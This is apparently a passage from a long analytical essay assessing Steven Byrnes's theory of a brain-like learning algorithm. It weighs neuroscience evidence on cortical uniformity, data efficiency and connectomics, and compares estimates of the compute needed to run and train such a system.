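The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When an electrode went straight down, the neurons along its path mostly responded to the same kind of stimulus at the same place on the body. He concluded that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns. In 1978 he proposed that every column performs essentially the same computation, and that the visual and auditory areas differ mainly because they receive different inputs and send their outputs to different places.

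*The Cerebral Cortex*, an introductory essay, treats cortical columns as an outdated concept, because anatomists have not found the circuit that should form a column and do not agree on what the word means. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell reported in 1980 that the number of neurons beneath a small patch of cortex is about the same in almost every area and species, but Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group found in 2008 that it varies threefold among primates. Byrnes can accept both corrections, because he needs a common learning rule, which could be the same even where the number of neurons differs.

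The best experiments on this question used ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets, removing the brain areas where nerve fibres from the eye usually end and cutting the connection from the ear to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex developed on visual signals. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that many neurons there responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The neurons' preferred angles also formed a similar map across the cortex, though a less orderly one.

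Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether the animals could see with this tissue. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light that the normal hemisphere could detect. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They stopped doing so after the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Their vision through the rewired pathway was less sharp than normal.

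This is strong evidence that a sensory area's input determines much of what it learns to do, but weaker evidence that the area starts blank. The poorer map and blurred vision suggest that the auditory cortex has some built-in settings. The experiments compared two sensory areas, so they don't show whether the areas that plan and reason use the same rule.

### What a small genome allows

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes. The adult brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of every synapse would take about 680 terabytes, or 900,000 times the size of the genome. Genes must therefore specify rules for growing and adjusting connections rather than each individual connection.

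The genome has plenty of room for complicated rules. Many genes are needed just to keep any cell alive. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the science organisation Convergent Research, made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* in December 2025, noting how many genes people share with yeast. But if just 1 per cent of the genome described the brain's design, that would still be 7.5 megabytes, or 150,000 lines of computer code at 50 characters a line. The comparison is loose, because a gene is not a line of code. The genome is too short to specify a brain full of inherited facts, but it could easily hold thousands of separate tricks.

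Byrnes's argument from chimpanzees similarly shows only that the last step to human intelligence was small. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated some six or seven million years ago, and the two species' genomes now differ in roughly 35 million single letters, a little over 1 per cent. Most of those differences probably have no effect. Marblestone agrees that a small number of genes can account for the step, and compares it to building a network with eight layers instead of six, or adjusting a reward function. But a programmer who wants to take the same step must first have the equivalent of a chimpanzee brain, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

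Nicaraguan Sign Language is harder to interpret than Byrnes's use of it suggests. Deaf children in Managua began to meet in large numbers when special schools opened there in the late 1970s. They pooled the gestures they had used at home, and younger children turned the result into a language with a grammar. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) asked signers of different ages to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Spanish speakers showed the rolling and the descent in one gesture as they talked, and the oldest signers often did too. Signers who joined the community later usually made two signs in sequence, one for rolling and one for going down. They had added a structure that was mostly absent from the signing they saw.

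As Byrnes says, the children clearly did more than imitate. But linguists who believe in an inborn capacity for grammar cite the same case for their view, so it gives little support to learning from scratch. Known algorithms can also produce a simple version of the effect. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained simulated agents that had to tell each other where to go, and the agents developed separate symbols for actions and landmarks without any human language to copy. Training an LLM on text with no grammar creates no comparable pressure to develop one.

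### What animals are born with

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to inborn wiring. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and young spiders are ready to hunt. Zador accepts that the genome is far too small to list the connections in an adult brain. He calls this limit a genomic bottleneck, and thinks it led to the evolution of compact wiring rules that let animals do many things immediately and learn others quickly. If this is also true of the human cortex, an engineer who copied only its learning rule would build a system that learns much more slowly than a child.

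Byrnes would attribute the colt's walking and similar abilities to the Steering Subsystem. An experiment by Murphy, MacLean and Hamilton (1981) partly supports him. They removed the cortex of newborn hamsters, which still grew up to play and care for their young. So inborn behaviour doesn't prove that the cortex contains inborn skills, and evidence against Byrnes has to come from the cortex itself.

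Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys that never saw a face, because their keepers wore masks. The monkeys' visual cortex developed patches that respond to hands, but not the patches that respond to faces in other monkeys. Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed models of faces and other objects. One region responded more strongly to faces, in about the same place as in sighted people. Together these results suggest that the cortex learns about faces from experience, but that earlier wiring influences where it does so. Byrnes's theory allows for that, because he grants that genes fix the large-scale connections.

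The differences between cortical areas are harder to interpret. The fourth layer is thick in the primary visual cortex and almost absent from the motor cortex. In monkeys, typical neurons in the prefrontal cortex have more than ten times as many sites for incoming connections as those in the primary visual cortex. Tasic and colleagues (2018) classified cells from a visual and a frontal area of the mouse cortex by their active genes. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron occurred in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one.

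Byrnes can regard such differences as settings of one algorithm, much as engineers give the layers of a network different sizes. That may be correct, but it makes his claim hard to refute unless someone specifies which differences would be too large to count as settings. The clearest case would be a difference in how synapses change during learning, but nobody has compared the learning rules of many cortical areas in enough detail to say whether such a difference exists.

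Crows solve problems well without a six-layered cortex. *My computational framework for the brain*, an earlier account of Byrnes's theory, treats the corresponding structure in birds, the pallium, as functionally equivalent. If he is right, the algorithm doesn't depend on the six layers, and many details in the neuroscience literature may be irrelevant to anyone trying to copy it.

### Whether deep learning has already found it

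Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, believes machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. In *How to evolve a brain* (2022), he divides the brain much as Byrnes does, with reward and reflexes in older regions near its base and complex sensory processing in the cortex around them. But *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) compares the brain with existing networks by size to judge how close those networks are to AGI. That comparison would tell us little if the two used fundamentally different algorithms.

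A good deal of evidence supports Millidge's view. Marblestone told Patel that networks trained to classify pictures predict activity in the visual system better than other models in computational neuroscience do. Antikythera's *Ourselves* discusses images that researchers had altered to make such networks misclassify them. In 2018 many people took these errors as proof that deep learning was nothing like biological vision, but in 2022 researchers reported that they could fool the primate visual system in the same way. A University of Oxford group has modelled the layers of the cortex as a system that learns by predicting its own input, which is also how developers train LLMs. The Transmitter reports that many scientists see the humanlike output of very un-brain-like networks as a sign that biological details don't matter.

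AI's history encouraged this view. DeepMind's 2013 Atari player drew on research into memory and dopamine. But by about 2020, according to Asterisk, many AI researchers had accepted Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple methods with enough data and computing power beat hand-crafted detail.

None of this identifies the brain's learning rule. Two different algorithms that learn from the same images may form similar internal representations because both pick up the structure of those images. Developers train networks by backpropagation, which passes the output error back through the network to work out how each parameter should change. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why neurons probably can't do this exactly. Exact backpropagation would require feedback that mirrors the forward connections, separate phases for the forward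 and backward signals, and coordinated updates across many layers. Researchers have designed substitutes that neurons could carry out, but on current evidence these do not match backpropagation on leading AI tasks. The brain may therefore use a rougher version of a known method, or a better one that nobody has thought of.

Marblestone places more of the answer below the cortex. His hunch is that AI researchers have neglected the specific rewards and other training signals that evolution gave the brain, many of which operate in particular areas or at particular ages. He describes how a simple reflex could train a much more general reaction:

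1. An innate circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and triggers a flinch.
2. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever is active in the cortex just before it.
3. The cortex has meanwhile learned the concept of a spider, which also becomes active when someone says the word.
4. The predictor can now respond to the sentence "there's a spider on your back", although the innate circuit has detected nothing.

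Evolution needs to specify only the first reflex and the predictor. Patel suggested that a thousand rewards, at one line of code each, would take up little of the genome. As evidence for the view, Marblestone cites the far greater variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex, as one would expect if genes wire those regions in detail. This variety shows where genes specify special circuits, but it doesn't show that those circuits make people intelligent, since a large collection of reflexes would need varied cells too.

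Marblestone's later remarks weaken the claim that reward functions are the missing ingredient for AI. When Patel asked what drives a capable machine would need, Marblestone mentioned curiosity and an interest in others, called this "pretty minimal", and added that a system that started as an LLM might need even less. He thinks the main reason to study the Steering Subsystem is to make AI safe. He explains children's learning largely by brain structures below the cortex, but his remarks suggest that developers may not need to copy much of them. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gap. Marblestone does not claim to know what the cortex computes, and he does not strongly claim that LLMs will fail.

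If Millidge is right, the small group in Byrnes's scenario has no secret algorithm to find, and further progress depends mainly on scale and data. If the missing part lies below the cortex, developers might be able to add it to the large networks they already have. It could be quick to code once someone knows what it is, but evolution tuned it by testing variations over whole lifetimes, and engineers would need a way to find it with less computation.

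### How much data people learn from

People seem to learn from far less data than machines do, and this is the most familiar reason to suspect that the brain has a better algorithm. By the age of 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 110,000 times as many words as the child heard for DeepSeek-V3 and 300,000 times as many for Llama 4 Scout.

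Known methods can learn more from the number of words a child hears than this ratio suggests. In 2023 the BabyLM Challenge asked researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues reported that, on the organisers' tests, the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words. Many of the tests concerned grammar, such as whether a model gives a higher probability to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks". However, the best models went through the text hundreds of times, so they made up for having less data by using more computation. In the 2024 challenge, an entry's score was strongly related to how much computation it used. These results show that 100 million words are enough to learn a lot of English grammar, but not that known methods can produce a teenager's general competence from the same words.

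*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that several ordinary causes account for the difference. One is that people bring prior knowledge to new tasks. Dubey and colleagues (2018) compared a simple video game with versions that disguised its ladders, monsters and other objects. People finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than twenty when the main visual clues were missing. By the same reasoning, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours draws on nearly two decades of experience.

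Children also learn from much more than words. The essay estimates that the eyes send 12 million bits of information per second, and compares the total by age 12 with a large text corpus. Byrnes replied in the comments that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent, though he had not double-checked these figures. The last row below is based on them.

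| Source | Approximate information |
|---|---|
| 40 trillion tokens of text | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Visual input to a sighted child by age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| All sensory input to a child born deaf and blind, by age 12 | under 1.2 × 10¹³ bits |

A sighted child thus receives about 15 times as much information as the text contains, while a child born deaf and blind receives less than a tenth as much. Byrnes points out that blind and deafblind people are basically as intelligent and competent as others, except where the missing sense matters directly. This is a strong objection to explaining human intelligence by the quantity of sensory data. The 2024 BabyLM results don't support that explanation either, because no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline.

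The essay's third cause is the brain's size. Larger networks need less data to reach the same accuracy, and the brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as Claude Mythos is rumoured to have parameters. The usual formula, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average prediction penalty, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the penalty that no model can avoid. A and B are constants, and corrected estimates put α and β at about 0.35 and 0.37. A model that starts with the most compute-efficient balance of N and D can reach the same L with about a quarter of the data if it is made 15 times as large. Even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh of the data. The formula comes from much smaller models than these, but if it is even roughly right, size explains little of a 100,000-fold difference.

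Model-based reinforcement learning also needs less data. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each Atari game, EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, beats the human benchmark on 15 of 26 games. It fails badly where rewards are rare, scoring 100 in Private Eye against about 70,000 for people. Byrnes considers the comparison with people unfair, because such systems replay and imagine a great deal between real moves. A person who replays a chess game mentally mostly stops attending to the world, so human replay takes the place of new experience.

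Byrnes also argues that no general algorithm known today could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. He denies having compared thirty hours of practice with millions of miles of driving. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing, particularly about how to train a world model that supports continued learning, but puts a 60 per cent chance on a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

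That would be impressive, but if the two years are continuous, it is still nearly 600 times as much driving as the teenager gets. The essay shows that the raw ratios exaggerate the gap. Its conclusion that known methods can close most of the remaining gap is a forecast, since nobody has combined them in a system that learns as broadly as a child. Byrnes concedes that an account of brains as enormous LLMs is coherent, and says that data efficiency was never his main reason for expecting AGI to need little computing power.

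### What a wiring map can show

One way to try to settle the dispute is to map the cortex in detail. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue for the electron microscope, the researchers had recorded activity from about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare what many neurons responded to with how they were connected.

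Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together their fibres ran. One would expect this from Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. But the finding fits more than one learning rule, because an artificial network that the team trained on a simple classification task developed similar patterns.

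The project also produced an AI model of the mouse's visual cortex, which Stanford's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* calls a digital twin. Such a model can predict how neurons will respond to a new film without using the method by which the mouse learned to see, so its success is weak evidence about the algorithm the cortex uses.

Synapses preserve some traces of learning. Using an earlier, smaller MICrONS map, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2022) found that when one neuron connects twice to the same partner, the two synapses tend to be similar in size. Since both synapses had experienced the same activity in the two neurons, this suggests that activity helps determine their strength. It does not show what other signals take part, such as dopamine or feedback about errors. To identify those, researchers need to watch synapses change while an animal learns, because a map of dead tissue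 records only one moment.

MICrONS also covers only visual areas of one mouse's brain, so it can't show whether the rest of the cortex follows the same plan. Marblestone wants whole-brain maps partly for this purpose. He told Patel that researchers still don't know whether the prefrontal cortex connects to the auditory cortex the same way it connects to the visual cortex. He thinks a map would place many constraints on theories of learning, but scientists would have to combine these with ideas from AI. The Wellcome Trust had estimated that the first complete map of a mouse brain would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a group that Convergent Research supports, is trying to reduce that to tens of millions, though a human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's.

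## How much computing power would be needed

Counting the signals that neurons exchange gives a rough estimate of how much computing the brain does, and it doesn't require understanding the brain's learning algorithm. The estimate is most relevant to the speed, in FLOP/s, that a computer needs to run a trained system as fast as a person thinks. The total FLOP needed to train the system from random parameters also depends on how much experience the algorithm needs. The first working version may be far less efficient than later ones, and nothing in biology shows by how much.

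In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, could run an AGI at human speed. By AGI he meant a system as good at science as von Neumann, and his estimate was for three years after the method for building one had become widely known. He gave 85 per cent to the weaker claim that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or more. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects about one gaming card to be enough for training an AGI as well as running it, and he expects researchers to reach that efficiency before the approach looks important to anyone else. This is a much stronger claim with weaker evidence.

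### From synapses to operations per second

Most estimates of the brain's computing speed start from one multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

A spike is the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals to others. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the research funder Open Philanthropy, filled in the numbers after consulting more than 30 experts:

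1. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain couldn't afford the energy if they all did. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith assumes 0.1 to 1, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
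3. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent this with one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP, in case it matters how the effect builds up and fades.

Carlsmith's estimates of the computing power needed to do what the brain does range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He does not claim to have found the minimum, since there may be ways to do the same things with less computing power. He also assumes that the right software exists and that the computer has enough memory.

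The multiplication counts no computation for idle synapses. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. Modeling when each neuron fires also takes computation, and the amount varies greatly between models. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the currents in a neuron, take about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A simpler model, in which a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold, takes at most 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neuroscientists can't easily tell which model is good enough, because they don't know what most circuits are for.

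Two checks do not rely on counting synapses. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations a second. This is in the lower half of Carlsmith's range, but the retina may not be typical of the brain. Anders Sandberg started from the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit and found that a 20-watt brain can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. This limit excludes only the most extreme estimates.

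Byrnes chooses the low end of the range for each factor. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses, partly because the higher count seems to be based on every neuron having as many connections as the well-connected ones in the cortex. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1, and that one FLOP per arriving spike is plenty. He calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 is rated at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

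He then divides the estimate by perhaps another 100, because programmers would write the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons that carry it out. He says openly that he is not justifying this figure. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication would take orders of magnitude more. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A near-perfect emulator of it struggled to keep up on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while less exact emulators had run well enough on 25-megahertz machines.

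That is a 120-fold difference, which happens to be close to Byrnes's factor. But the programmers of the looser versions could check on the screen whether the game worked, and nobody can yet make an equivalent check for the cortex. Even with that check, the programmers used a processor about eight times as fast as the console's.

Other people's estimates vary much more widely. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI could eventually run on a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after centuries of work. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. In early 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects they were imagining larger versions of existing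 models.

| Estimate for running at human speed | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards at rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with the extra factor of 100 | 10¹² | 1/80 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Dalrymple | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |

### Sparse signals and memory traffic

A graphics card runs fastest when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, because it can then use each number it fetches from memory many times. In the brain, however, most neurons are silent at any moment, and each connects to a tiny fraction of the others. Cannell (2023) argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain's 10¹⁴ operations a second are therefore equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ on a chip designed for full grids, because the chip would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. A comment under *Thoughts on hardware /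 compute requirements for AGI* puts the figure at 10¹⁷, assuming that the grid has ten places for every real synapse and that the program goes through all of them 100 times a second.

A program could skip the zeros, but memory bandwidth would then limit its speed. The RTX 4090 fetches about 10¹² bytes a second, so it has to perform about 83 operations on each byte to reach its rated speed. If the strength of a synapse takes up one byte, and the program fetches it whenever a spike arrives, the card could process 10¹² spikes a second, about 1 per cent of its rated speed. Simulating a brain with 10¹⁴ spikes arriving each second would take 100 cards, or ten for 10¹³ spikes, the bottom of Byrnes's range.

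Storing all those strengths would take even more hardware. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses fill 100 terabytes, which would take more than 4,000 of the 24-gigabyte cards. Cannell puts the brain's capacity at perhaps 10 terabytes, which would take about 420 cards. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post estimated 68 terabytes and 960 data-centre chips, and guessed that the whole installation would cost $50 million.

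Companies that run LLMs reduce the memory problem by serving many users at once, so that each parameter they fetch from memory contributes to many answers. Copies of a brain-like learner could also share fetches, but only while their parameters stayed identical. Byrnes expects the learner to keep changing its parameters as it works, so the copies might not be able to share fetches for long.

### How much a person knows

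Byrnes answers that a program wouldn't need to store every synapse, because the brain has far more synapses than it has things to remember. His estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* goes like this:

1. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which engineers could probably compress to 100 gigabytes.
2. GPT-3 contains perhaps 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of this kind would then fit into one gigabyte.
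3. About a tenth of the cortex seems to store such knowledge, so the whole cortex stores about ten gigabytes, or roughly 10¹¹ bits.

Ten gigabytes of stored information would be about 0.001 bits for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. A person would accumulate that much by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years, which Byrnes thinks may be too high an estimate. The RTX 4090 could read through all ten gigabytes 100 times a second. He doubts that it would need to, since most memories seem to be dormant. For example, someone looking at a painting may not think of a silly drawing from school until a friend mentions it.

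Byrnes offers a few explanations for the surplus of synapses. A synapse calculates as well as stores, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Each small patch of the visual cortex also has to learn separately to detect edges, whereas a program can learn this once and apply it to the whole image. But the visual cortex is only 18 per cent of the neocortex, and he has no equally neat explanation for most of the rest.

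Byrnes has since become less sure of the figure. In June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, or about 10¹² bits. He left the 75 per cent unchanged because he had allowed himself some slack. But a 24-gigabyte card can't hold 100 gigabytes, and even if it could, it could read that much only ten times a second. A PC can keep the remainder in slower memory, which would work if most knowledge is dormant.

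Measurements of synapses give a much larger figure for memory. According to Carlsmith, Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse can hold at least 4.7 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 59 terabytes, nearly 600 times Byrnes's revised limit. Both figures could be right, because a learner may need more capacity than it ends up using. Developers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes accepts this, and suggests that the cortex uses the extra capacity to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be true. He guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of spikes involve these hypotheses. His whole answer about memory for a learner that never stops learning depends on that guess.

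Cannell also objected, as Byrnes summarises him, that storing information more compactly requires more computation. In computer graphics, for example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but the program has to use all the network's parameters to work out a single point, whereas a larger table needs only a few look-ups. If the brain uses extra synapses to save operations, an engineer can't combine the brain's low operation count with a compressed memory.

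Byrnes tests this objection by comparing the cortex with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a word fragment and learn from it. A tenth of the cortex, running at 10¹³ FLOP/s, would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. GPT-3 therefore needs a tenth as many operations, the opposite of what the objection implies. Under the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter, GPT-3 needs about 10¹² FLOP, which shrinks its advantage to a factor of three. The comparison assumes that one word fragment from GPT-3 is worth about as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought, and people who think the brain's extra synapses explain its intelligence have no reason to accept that. Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after hearing Cannell's criticism.

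### Training from scratch

The total compute needed for training depends on the brain's processing speed and the length of an upbringing. A brain that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²³ FLOP. At the price used to calculate Greenblatt's thousandfold gap ($200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP), this would cost about $67,000.

Byrnes's own figure is lower, at 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵. One RTX 4090 running at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would take 7.6 years to do that much computation, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he writes of "many months" on a single card. Ten H100s would take 58 days at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, or 23 days at their rated speed of about 10¹⁵, but he expects them to take a couple of weeks. The table converts his statements into total compute, taking "many months" to mean ten months.

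| Statement | Training compute implied |
|---|---|
| 20 years at his upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Two weeks on ten H100s | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Ten months on one RTX 4090 | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 20 years at 10¹² FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Byrnes's direct statements about training differ by a factor of about nine, which isn't much for guesses of this kind. They are harder to reconcile with his estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind. If a card can only just run a mind at human speed, a twenty-year upbringing takes twenty years. To finish in ten months, the card would have to run the learner 24 times as fast. Training on one card in ten months therefore requires either most of the hundredfold saving that Byrnes did not justify or the shortened childhood that he expects developers to provide. His estimate for running a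 mind depends on neither.

The card can run faster than 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, approaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it multiplies dense matrices of low-precision numbers. At that speed, 2 × 10²² FLOP would take less than eight months. All of Byrnes's statements about training would then roughly agree with one another, but only for an algorithm with the dense structure that Cannell says the brain lacks.

Cannell estimates that training a human-level system on graphics chips takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $670,000 to $67 million at the price above. He puts a lifetime of brain activity at 10²³ memory operations, and a high-end chip performs only about 10¹² a second. A program that had to repeat them all would take about three years on 1,000 chips.

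Training offers a way around this limit. A thousand copies of the learner could go through different experiences with the same parameters and then combine what they had learned, so the chip would fetch each parameter once for all of them. LLM developers do much the same with text, and by Cannell's figures GPT-4 performed about 1,000 FLOP per memory operation. Byrnes also expects learners to gather experience in parallel. But people use what they learn one day to make sense of the next, and nobody knows how much a brain-like learner would gain from living through a thousand days in parallel.

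All these figures assume a mature algorithm. Greenblatt estimates that the first version that works would need about 1,000 times as much computing power. Byrnes does not rule this out. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he lists the ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The most likely is that researchers miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with more computing power. He accepts that they might still be missing it years later.

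### One lifetime or all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used his estimates in a 2020 draft report that forecast when developers could afford to train AI that transforms the economy. She compared several "anchors", quantities from biology or machine learning that might be close to the training compute required. Her lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. This is ten times the figure based on Byrnes's upper limit because Cotra assumed that the brain does more computation per second.

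Her evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since neurons first appeared. It assumes about 10²¹ animals are alive at any time, most with nervous systems as simple as a tiny worm's, each performing roughly 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they perform 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That much computation would cost about $7 × 10²² at $200,000 per 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

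The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ because the lifetime anchor takes the brain's design as given and counts only the computation one person's brain does. The evolution anchor also counts the search for that design, including all the animals that did not improve it. If people work out the learning algorithm by thinking and experimenting with small programs, they avoid nearly all of the computation in that search. If they had to find it by testing random variations over whole lifetimes, they would need some of that computation, though presumably much less than evolution used, since evolution was not selecting for intelligence in most of those animals. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 per cent and the evolution anchor 10 per cent. She put most of the rest on estimates in between, based on how much training existing kinds of neural network need.

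Those networks need far more training than people do. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, estimated that training an AI would take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. For a system that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a ratio of 300 million would mean about 10³⁰ FLOP of training.

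Byrnes can't fully explain the difference. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a brain of this size would ideally learn for millions of years, but no animal lives that long. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is the main reason, because he thinks the brain's memory is too small and because people's skills tend to level off. People do become competent within 20 years, but the human ratio will apply to a machine only if somebody finds an algorithm that learns as efficiently.

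### Measurements that would narrow the range

Biologists can estimate the number of synapses, the average firing rate and the length of an upbringing, each to within a factor of about ten. The other inputs are guesses about an algorithm that nobody has: the FLOP per spike, the compute saved by not simulating neurons, the amount of useful memory and the inefficiency of the first version. Each of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, so a better count of synapses would improve the overall estimate very little.

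The estimate of the average firing rate is the easiest to improve. Electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that over 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Recordings that sampled neurons without this bias could remove most of the uncertainty about the average.

Byrnes's factor of 100 is harder to measure, and a small animal would be the best place to start. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, they had no simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. If they had one, they could remove details until the behaviour broke down, then compare the computing power used by the full simulation with the least that still reproduced the behaviour. This would give a measured saving for the worm, whereas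 Byrnes's factor is a guess, though the saving for the cortex might be larger or smaller.

More recordings alone probably won't be enough. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part. They found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

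Researchers would need a working learner, even a small one, to measure memory and training requirements. They could compress its parameters until its skills deteriorated, once after training and once while it was still learning, to distinguish the capacity it needs to store what it knows from the capacity it needs to learn. They could also count how many bytes it fetches for each operation, and compare what it learns from a thousand parallel experiences with what it learns from a thousand successive ones. They can run these tests on descendants of MuZero today, but the results would apply to Byrnes's learner only to the extent that the two learn in the same way.

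## How far such systems have come and what warning they would give

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Nobody has built a brain-like learner in Byrnes's sense, but several existing programs have the same main parts. The best known is DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). Like MuZero, it has an actor, a critic and a learned world model. MuZero uses its world model to search through possible moves before each action, whereas DreamerV3 uses its model to generate sequences of events on which the actor and critic practise. DreamerV3's world model also learns to reconstruct the images it receives, whether or not they matter for reward, and the developers found that most of its performance came from this training. In that respect it is closer than MuZero to Byrnes's picture of the brain.

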